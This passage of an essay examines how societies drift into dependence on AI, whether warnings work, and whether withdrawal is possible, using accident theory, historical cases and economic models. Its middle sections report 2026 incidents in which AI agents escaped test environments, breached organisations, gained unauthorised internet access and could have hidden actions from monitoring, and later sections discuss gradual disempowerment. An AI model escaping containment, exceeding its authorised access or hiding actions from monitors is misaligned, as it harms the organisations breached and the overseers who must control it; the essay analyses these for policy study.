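The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation moving within three limits. If it crosses the first it goes bankrupt, if it crosses the second its staff have more work than they can bear, and if it crosses the third it has accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways of working to avoid overload. Both pressures push the organisation towards accidents.

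Managers see the accounts every month and staff know when they are tired, but nobody notices the limit of safe operation until they cross it. Rasmussen thought layers of protection make the limit harder to notice, because dropping one safeguard has no visible effect while the others still work.

Suppose the scan reader makes one potentially fatal error a year. The radiologists miss one in ten of these errors, and ward doctors miss one in ten of those that get past the radiologists, so a patient dies about once in a hundred years. If the radiologists stop checking, a patient dies about once in ten years. The risk has risen tenfold, yet there is a 74% chance that nobody dies in the next three years, in which case the board would see lower costs and no harm. The radiologists who checked the scans were also the hospital's fallback, so the saving weakens both the checks and the fallback.

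Rasmussen's model is a picture without equations and gives no way to measure the distance to the limit. It can also explain almost any accident afterwards. Airlines have become much safer despite decades of severe cost pressure, so drift is not inevitable. But airlines have regulators who constantly counter that pressure. Rasmussen doubted that occasional safety campaigns would be enough, because the pressures remain when a campaign ends.

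### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

A near miss is an event, but dependence may grow through changes too small to count as one. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how long people keep remarking on a change in the weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts made in the mainland United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted the weather-related posts from each county each week. They then compared each week's temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same county and week.

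People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But they stopped commenting on unusual cold once it had returned every year for more than five years. Comments on hot, humid weather faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

Extreme temperatures still bothered people. Even posts that did not mention the weather became more negative during them, and the effect remained after five to ten years of exposure. Moore and colleagues conclude that people's expectations had changed but that they had adapted very little.

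When their baseline moves, people can miss a change of any size if the change is slow enough. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.05°C a year and people compare it with four years earlier, so they notice a rise of 0.2°C. After fifty years the total rise is 2.5°C, but they still notice only 0.2°C. In Moore and colleagues' projections for a century of high emissions, the weather would seem cooler than normal in about a quarter of years.

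Twitter users are not the whole population, and people can know that the climate is changing without posting about it. Working with AI is also very different from living with the weather. If the same window applied, by the end of 2030 it would lie entirely after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and people would be comparing their work with other years in which they already had AI. A written record from before adoption, such as the number of scans the hospital's staff could read at the time of purchase, stays the same as the window moves.

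### Will there be an alarm that everyone accepts?

People who notice a danger may still wait for others to react. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough.

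In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on catastrophic risk from AI, based an argument about AI on this experiment. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that nothing would serve as such an alarm for AGI before AGI arrived.

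One of his reasons is that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Another reason is that people can explain every milestone away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, it was reasonable to conclude that chess needed less general intelligence than people had thought. Forecasts offer little help either. In one survey, AI researchers estimated that machines would have an even chance of doing all human work better and more cheaply in 121 years when asked about occupations, but in 44 years when asked about tasks.

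Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, accepts that people act less on a risk when others are watching, but she doubts that they need an alarm or that alarms work as Yudkowsky describes (Grace, 2021). She describes a rerun of the smoke experiment in which people in a group stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. She also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

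In her view, societies usually respond to danger as evidence builds up, discussion grows and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. She thinks this response is slower than it should be, but that societies are far from paralysed. Some of her evidence is anecdotal, including a collection of tweets by people ignoring alarms. It shows that people don't always act when there is an alarm, but it doesn't show that they usually act in time without one.

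The disagreement is therefore mainly about speed. Gradual concern may be enough for a danger that grows over thirty years but not for one that grows over three. Alarms can still be useful even though, as Grace points out, they are rare. People had to design and install fire alarms, and they could create a similar alarm for AI by agreeing in advance on a result that would trigger action.

The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a fire alarm, which would convince people that AGI is near, from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. Several warning shots occurred in 2026.

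### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing unreleased models, its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI tools and data. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the platform traced about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

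Other cases soon followed. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions during security evaluations.

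The number of reported incidents grew as people looked harder. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California's attorney general later alleged that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. These figures are counts of different things, and none is a count of successful attacks. A rising count can also be a good sign, as in aviation when pilots report more of their mistakes.

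### What stopped, and what started again

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing its most capable model so far, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

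On 20 September another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet during training. California alleges that the company noticed within minutes but that the training run continued for two more hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred.

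At the end of September, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, the release date of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was uncertain, according to Inc. Russia (2026). OpenAI has not confirmed that the breaches are the reason.

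One government response was an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the signatories agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

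Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the July incident "entirely foreseeable". The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to impose penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation on each of two defendants. At that rate, 80 violations would cost 400,000 dollars in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count many more violations, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the fine. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the suit singles out one company for a problem that all large developers have.

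There is little sign that people used AI less. The figures on adoption by US firms are too early to show an effect. Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that the company's revenue had grown strongly since August. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure, and revenue is a poor measure of use, but the report does not suggest that customers were leaving. Customers had little reason to leave, because most of the incidents happened while companies were testing or training models. The pauses removed no product that customers were already using.

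### Did the warnings work?

On the favourable reading, the incidents did warn people in time. The known damage was limited, and companies gave up weeks of training in a very competitive industry. OpenAI barred internet access during training, shelved a model and began letting outside researchers examine its internal systems. Six rival companies accepted audits, which would have been hard to imagine a year earlier. This all happened within five months and without a disaster. It looks much more like the gradual response Grace describes than like the inaction of people sitting in a room full of smoke.

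On the less favourable reading, the industry carried on largely as before despite the warnings. OpenAI had strengthened its security after July, but a model got out again in September. The pause that followed lasted 11 days. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected the safeguards on its products, but the evaluators had not verified this. According to Inc. Russia, one of the outside research groups given new access may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material.

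Both readings fit the facts so far, because a few months are too short to observe drift. NASA's engineers also investigated each damaged ring before the next flight. If a rival has gained an advantage over a year by allowing internet access during training, and OpenAI still bars it, the change has probably lasted. If OpenAI has instead granted one reasonable exception after another to its new restrictions, Vaughan's account will fit better.

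### What makes a failure an effective warning

The cases suggest that an accident or near miss warns people in time only under four conditions. People outside the organisation have to see the failure, and they have to be able to trace it to a cause. Those who could prevent the next failure have to lose something because of this one. And someone with legal powers has to investigate, because otherwise the organisation decides what counts as an incident and when to close the matter.

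| | Visible | Traced to a cause | Costly to those responsible | Inquiry with powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged shuttle rings, 1981–85 | Mainly to engineers and managers | Yes | Hardly | No, internal reviews |
| *Challenger*, 1986 | To the whole world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Within days | Yes | Somewhat, through the pauses | In part, since California began investigating in September |
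| A tumour the scan reader misses | Rarely | Rarely | No, the patient bears it | Rarely |

The fourth condition made a difference in 2026. According to California, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control by the time of the lawsuit but had told state investigators about more than 80. If that is correct, the public learned the larger number only because an authority had asked for it.

A near miss by definition does little damage, so it doesn't meet the condition that a failure must have serious consequences. Waiting for a failure that does meet it means waiting for the deaths that the warning was supposed to prevent, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. A regulator can avoid this by attaching serious consequences to near misses, for example by suspending a system until someone has explained what went wrong. The pauses at OpenAI had a similar effect, but the company chose when to end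 them.

*Columbia* shows that people may learn only about the part that broke, even from a failure that meets all four conditions. The incidents of 2026 likewise drew attention to how companies contain their models during testing and training, but did not test whether a hospital, a bank or an army could still work without AI. When a hospital loses its last person practised at reading scans, no patient is harmed that day, and any harm may not appear for years. The hospital's board must recognise this loss as a failure before it can learn from it.

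## Can a society withdraw from a technology it depends on?

A hospital board that recognises the loss of its last practised reader still has to reverse it, and a society that finds it depends on AI more than it wants to must likewise reduce that dependence. According to two recent arguments, the society may no longer be able to do so by then. Critics reply that people have fought unwelcome technologies before, and societies have several times given up something they had come to depend on.

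### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, whoever is in power. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the influence people have through being needed matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

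The nearest thing to such a society is what political scientists call a rentier state, which gets its money from oil or similar sources rather than from its citizens. Such governments can listen to their citizens less because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect everywhere. If machines do most of the work, including much of the security service's, and generate most of the tax revenue, a government loses little by neglecting its citizens. Citizens who no longer work also lose their means of influencing the government, because they have no labour to withhold.

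Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to rescue a failing one only moves the problem from one to the other. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for example, citizens would live on payments from a state that no longer needs anything from them, and the companies could use their profits to influence the state.

All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power, and without a visible decline. In the milder version, output grows, crime falls and elections take place on schedule, but the elections have less and less effect. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

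The argument holds only if AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, including policing and war, institutions behave well largely because they need people, and people fail to coordinate while they still have influence. The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it was one long before it found the oil. This suggests that institutions built when a state needed its people can outlast some of that need. But Norway still taxes its people and relies on them to run everything, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state barely needed them, which is the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

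They call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible" but do not predict a threshold, and they list where the tipping points lie as an open research question. Their argument could hold without a tipping point. Suppose that a general strike would cost a government 90% of its revenue today, and that AI takes over enough work to lower this by 5 percentage points a year. If the government gives in only to strikes that would cost it more than 30%, strikes stop working in the twelfth year. Nothing unusual happens that year, and nobody finds out unless someone calls a strike. This would be a point of no return without any tipping. There would be tipping if a government that no longer fears strikes also sped up the replacement of workers.

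### Damage that adds up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different route, in which society breaks down instead of carrying on without people's influence. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller harms wear down a society's resilience until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Discussions of existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, usually concern one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine.

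Her scenario is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are open to hackers, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source, and governments, too busy at home to cooperate, drift into wars. Each of the earlier problems makes the blackout worse.

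In the ball-and-well analogy, the harms make the well shallower and the attack throws the ball out. Kasirzadeh refers to critical thresholds throughout, so she assumes they exist, but she leaves their values to other work and calls the search for early-warning signals an open question.

Her hypothesis requires the harms to interact and to arrive faster than people repair them. It does not require AI to replace people or to become much more capable than it is. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100. New harms lower this capacity by 8 a year, and repairs such as better security or new laws raise it by 5. After twenty years the society can absorb only 40, so a shock of size 45, which it would have survived in the first year, now makes it collapse. If repairs also added 8 a year, it could absorb a shock of that size indefinitely. The argument therefore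 depends on whether harms outpace repairs, and nobody has measured either rate.

The weakest premise is that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast damage can spread, but most economies were growing again within a year or so, and the same connections helped distribute vaccines.

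### Why people might fight back

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both accounts leave out how people respond when a technology harms them, and include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects conflict, protest and political movements that would check the harm or at least change the course of events. He also expects countries with different laws and traditions to take different paths, so a global and permanent loss of influence seems unlikely to him.

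He calls the strongest form of this reaction a "social singularity", in which people's expectation of very powerful AI disrupts society before the AI itself does. The disruption might then slow or stop AI development, so a prediction that people will lose control could help prevent that loss of control.

Jedlička overstates the omission a little. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect governments to use AI-assisted surveillance to suppress it. But he is right that neither account explains why people would lose so many of these conflicts.

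His historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He admits that their direct effect was often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the textile machines stayed in use. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not come back on the old scale after the Swing Riots, although the courts transported hundreds of the rioters to Australia.

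More recently, after Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, the studios agreed not to count AI-generated text as a writer's work and not to make writers use AI. Jedlička points out that the people whose jobs AI threatens are often highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than weavers were.

Yet the writers won because the studios could not make films without them. If AI had been able to write the scripts, the studios could have waited. This illustrates Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which also applies to the resistance Jedlička expects, since most of its strength comes from people still being needed. That resistance is therefore strongest early on, when the harm is smallest and the fewest people are angry. Jedlička also expects some people to defend AI. Workers, suppliers and investors whose income depends on it could form an "AI-loyalist"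 bloc, which would grow as AI spreads.

He also concedes that upheavals are hard to predict, so events might follow the gradual scenarios for years before anyone rebels. Societies have corrected their course before, he grants, but we know mostly about the ones that did, so their record doesn't guarantee that societies will do so with AI.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a calmer reason for optimism, which is that they expect AI to take decades to spread. They argue that people and organisations change how they work much more slowly than AI methods are invented or products are built. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators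 insist on evidence. In a 2024 survey they cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

If they are right, people will have time to discover failures, pass laws and train for new kinds of work. That time would help greatly with changes that come too fast for a society to follow, but less with a slow, easily overlooked loss of fallbacks, such as the disappearance of ocean liners.

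The record so far does not clearly support or refute the prediction of slow change. Most American firms still do not report using AI, which fits the prediction, but some programmers and the Pentagon came to rely on AI within two or three years.

### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's loss of Russian gas shows what can happen when a country has to give up something it thought it could not do without. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was buying about 55% of its gas from Russia. Two weeks later, a group of economists published a forecast that a cut-off would cost Germany 1 to 3% of output in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the cost at 6 to 12%. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a cut-off could destroy the German economy, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

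Germany decided to keep buying Russian gas. Russia began to cut deliveries through its main pipeline in June 2022 and stopped them completely at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, compare the forecasts with what followed. The German economy grew by almost 2% in 2022 as a whole, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. From July 2022 to March 2023 Germany used about 20% less gas than in earlier years. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. Production of chemicals, glass and other goods that need a lot of energy fell by up to 20%, but the rest of industry hardly suffered, partly because firms could import the products they no longer made.

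The pessimists had reasoned that if gas is essential, a fifth less gas means a fifth less output. This is true only if nothing at all can replace it. Economists measure how easily other things can do so by an elasticity of substitution, which is zero if they cannot. Moll and colleagues calculate that with an elasticity of just 0.05, losing 20% of the gas lowers output by only 2.7%. If gas makes up 1% of the economy's costs, the formula that gives this figure is

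Y = (0.01 × G⁻¹⁹ + 0.99)^(−1/19),

where G is the gas available and Y is output, both as a share of the normal level. The exponent −19 follows from the elasticity, as (0.05 − 1)/0.05. The same formula also shows where the reassurance ends:

| Gas lost | Output lost if nothing can replace gas | Output lost with an elasticity of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% |

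A little flexibility almost eliminates the cost of a moderate shortage but helps much less in a severe one. Germany had to use only a fifth less gas because it replaced most of the lost Russian supply with other imports, including gas shipped from America. It mainly changed suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. The outcome would have been much worse if Germany had lost all its gas.

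Moll and colleagues were also judging their own forecast. The economist Tom Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, compares output with what research institutes had forecast before the invasion. He estimates a loss of 4.3% in one year, which is more than the same method gives for the first year of the pandemic. Real wages were 3.4% below the forecast, and their fall in 2022 was the largest since records began in 1950. His estimate includes the effects of everything that followed the invasion, such as higher interest rates and general uncertainty, so the loss of Russian gas probably accounts for only part of it. Even so, the exit was not cheap, and workers paid for much of it through lower real wages.

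Moll and colleagues name Krebs's forecast of 12% as one of the least accurate. Krebs says it was the upper end of a 5 to 12% range for a gas shortage that government decisions and luck prevented. Moll and colleagues doubt that Germany needed the luck. They calculate that if Russian deliveries had stopped as early as the end of March, Germany's gas stores would still have been about 25% full at the end of the winter, instead of 65%.

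In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, the economist Tarek Hassan (2023) pointed out that such forecasts assume governments leave people a reason to save. In 2023 the German government subsidised 80% of each household's usual gas consumption and left the rest at the full price, so a household that turned down its heating saved the full price of the gas it didn't use. A simple price cap would have protected people just as well, but they would have used more gas.

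In the spring of 2022, German leaders believed it was too late to give up Russian gas, because they expected the cost to be more than the country could bear. They decided against it, but the country survived when Russia cut off most of the supply a few months later. Societies can therefore overestimate how hard it is to withdraw, as well as underestimate it. Companies that sell AI and industries that use it may similarly warn a government that depends on it that withdrawing would cost too much, and some of those warnings will be exaggerated.

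### Giving up a chemical

The best-known example of societies deliberately giving up a technology is CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Within a few years, the United States and a few other countries banned them in most spray cans, as other propellants were readily available. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, and world CFC production recovered.

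British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of CFCs. They soon tightened this to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones, with exceptions for uses where no alternative was ready, such as asthma inhalers. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the substances the treaty covered.

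When the debate over CFCs began, there were no substitutes for them in refrigeration. DuPont, the largest producer, largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, once that changed. CFCs were a small part of its business, and it could hope to sell the replacements. Most consumers did not notice the switch, and rich countries paid poorer ones several billion dollars towards its cost.

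So a missing substitute is not always a reason to think withdrawal is impossible, since people may not look for one until they have to. But withdrawing from CFCs was easier than withdrawing from AI would be, because only a couple of dozen companies made them and anyone could detect cheating by measuring the air. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and it stopped within a few years of their first report. An AI model copied to a private computer leaves no such trace.

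Undoing the harm takes much longer than ending the use. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level only around 2066.

### Bringing back the sextant

The US Navy largely stopped teaching navigation by the stars, then brought it back. With satellite navigation (GPS) on every ship, the Naval Academy dropped its course in 1998, and the Navy ended most of its remaining training in the following decade. The Navy began teaching the method to ships' navigators again in 2011, and the Academy reinstated it in 2015, because an enemy might jam satellite signals or attack the computers that process them. Sharma and colleagues give this skill as an example of one that someone with GPS can lose without harm. The Navy evidently came to disagree, and the increase in jamming that airlines report suggests that its concern was reasonable.

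The Navy brought back celestial navigation with little effort. The first new lessons at the Academy took only a few hours. Knowledge of the method had also survived. Merchant officers still had to learn it for their licences, government observatories still published the tables of star positions, and officers who had graduated before 1998 were still serving. Had the Navy waited forty years, none of those officers would have remained.

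But it did not give up GPS. A good navigator with a sextant can fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to bring the ship home but not to guide a missile. The equivalent in the hospital would be keeping just enough radiologists in practice to read the urgent scans.

### Antibiotics

Societies have had much less success in cutting back the overuse of antibiotics, even though doctors understood the danger from the start. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria. In *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), Murray and colleagues estimate that resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

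Much antibiotic use is unnecessary. Researchers found in 2016 that at least 30% of the antibiotics prescribed to outpatients in the United States did not help them, often because they had a virus. Farmers also gave antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster. A British committee recommended restricting this in 1969, but the European Union did not complete its ban until 2006. Sweden had managed without such growth promoters since 1986, so the delay elsewhere was not due to a lack of alternatives.

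Reducing antibiotic use is difficult because the risks and benefits fall on different people. A doctor who refuses a prescription risks an angry patient today and, in rare cases, a missed infection, while the benefit goes to strangers, perhaps years later and in another country. The 200 hospitals that each saved money by cutting their readers present the same problem. Progress came faster once governments acted together, and sales of antibiotics for farm animals in 25 European countries fell by about half between 2011 and 2022. But resistant bacteria often persist after people use less of a drug, so part of the damage will remain.

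### Who would carry out the withdrawal?

| | Was there a substitute? | Who paid? | Did those who decided keep their power? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian gas | Yes, mainly gas from elsewhere | Workers, taxpayers and some industries | Yes, though Russia forced the exit | Complete in about three months |
| CFCs | For some uses at first, later for nearly all | Mainly producers and rich countries | Yes | Nearly complete in about twenty years |
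| Navigation by GPS alone | Yes, an old skill that others had kept | The Navy, very little | Yes | Fallback restored, GPS kept |
| Overuse of antibiotics | Often, since many uses were unnecessary | Doctors, patients and farmers, for the benefit of others | Yes | Partial after decades |

Withdrawal went quickly where substitutes were available and someone was willing or forced to pay. Antibiotics show that people can be fully able to act and still act late. But the fourth column has the same answer in every row, so these cases can't test the claim that matters most to Kulveit and colleagues. Germany did not need gas to work out how to live without it, and the negotiators in Montreal did not need CFCs to draft a treaty. In both cases, officials, scientists, courts and voters could judge and decide without relying on what they were giving up.

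There are also only four cases here, and three of them are known partly because something worked. Kulveit and colleagues offer a historical comparison in which people did lose their influence. Many Indigenous cultures in North America now have more tools and wider audiences for their art than ever before, but little say in how the surrounding states develop. However, those peoples lost their power mainly through conquest and disease rather than dependence on a technology, so the comparison illustrates the outcome better than the cause.

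AI differs from gas and CFCs because people use it for the work that a withdrawal requires. Suppose a health ministry wants every hospital to be able to read its urgent scans without AI. Someone has to estimate how many staff that takes, draft the rules, find the money, inspect the hospitals and answer the suppliers' lawyers. If the ministry has replaced the people who did this work with AI, it relies on AI to plan and enforce the change.

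This dependence does not have to prevent withdrawal. The ministry could first use its planning software to rebuild human scan reading, then rebuild its own staff. Germany similarly kept filling its stores with Russian gas for five months while it prepared for that supply to end. The approach fails if the ministry is withdrawing because people no longer trust the AI, or if the planning software and the scan reader run on the same model and a court has ordered both to be switched off. It also fails if nobody at the ministry can tell a good plan from a bad one.

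Handing work over to AI does not by itself prevent a society from taking it back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep the right to decide, alternatives, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. So far they have kept them. The American government withdrew a model from all users within hours, courts ruled on the Pentagon's dispute with its supplier, and OpenAI stopped its own training runs when its agents misbehaved. Whether or not these decisions were right, people were able to make them without machines preventing it.

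Whether a society can withdraw from AI depends partly on the order in which its institutions come to rely on it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the most consequential work changes last, regulators, courts and ministries will still have their own experts when hospitals and banks need help returning to work without AI. But the competitive pressures that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could push armies and governments to rely on AI early, as at least one Pentagon official already wants. A government could then keep all its current legal powers but need an AI system's advice to decide whether to use them.

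## What can be done if the point of no return cannot be located?

A health ministry may never find out how close its hospitals are to a point of no return. It can still work out whether a way to stop relying on the AI is worth paying for, because that depends on how likely the AI is to turn harmful and how bad the harm would be, not on where the threshold lies.

### The value of keeping a choice open

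Economists first made this argument about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible projects, such as flooding a valley, when the land's future value is uncertain. A government that waits can learn more about that value before deciding, an advantage it loses if it builds now. Arrow and Fisher called this advantage quasi-option value, which economists often shorten to option value.

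Suppose the hospital plans for two periods of five years. If it relies on the scan reader fully and lets its last practised radiologists go, it gains 10 million in each period. But with probability p the system turns harmful in the second period, perhaps because it copes badly with new scanners. The hospital then loses 40 million, because it has nobody to take over. Alternatively, it can keep enough readers in practice. This fallback costs 3 million, so the hospital gains only 7 million in the first period. In the second it gains 10 million if the system is still safe and nothing if it has to go back to its readers. On average, the two choices are worth:

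Full reliance: 10 + 10(1 − p) − 40p = 20 − 50p

Fallback: 7 + 10(1 − p) = 17 − 10p

| Probability of harm (p) | Full reliance | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| 7.5% | 16.25 | 16.25 |
| 10% | 15 | 16 |
| 20% | 10 | 15 |

The fallback is the better choice once p exceeds 7.5%. If the possible loss were 400 million instead of 40 million, this threshold would fall to 0.75%. If the loss stayed at 40 million but the hospital also had to pay for the fallback in the second period, the threshold would rise to about 14%. The board can use these figures without knowing which retirement or contract would make it impossible to go back.

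The readers are worth keeping only if the hospital learns in time that it needs them. With p at 10%, a hospital that kept its readers but never checked on the machine would go on using it and expect 12 million in all, less than under full reliance. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value as the average payoff from choosing after the facts are known, minus the best average payoff from choosing before. In the second period of the example, that is 9 − 5 = 4 million, which is more than the 3 million the fallback costs. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, have replaced uncertain future benefits with their average, which leaves this value out. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, argue that this mistake biases decisions towards going ahead at once.

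A real hospital might notice the harm in time in only half of cases, and its fallback might work in only four cases out of five. Keeping the fallback is then worthwhile only if p exceeds 7.5% / (0.5 × 0.8), or about 19%. Monitoring the machine and practising without it therefore matter as much as having the readers. Option value also doesn't always favour caution. If p is 5%, the hospital should rely fully on the machine, even though it can't go back.

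### How fast should people adopt?

A society can also keep its choices open by adopting a new technology slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. The more capable it has become by then, the more damage it does. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

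In one numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The probability therefore falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. Suppose half the sectors would be stuck with the new technology and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The best path then takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

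Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because it also means more damage if things go wrong, and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This holds only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. For smaller harms, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the figures are, so the 40 years are an illustration rather than a recommendation.

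In their model, firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The sectors that would harm others most may even adopt first, if they have least to lose themselves. A uniform tax on the technology would slow adoption in every sector but not change the order. Governments could change the order by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely while making high-risk ones wait. Such a rule could also keep regulators and courts independent of AI for longer.

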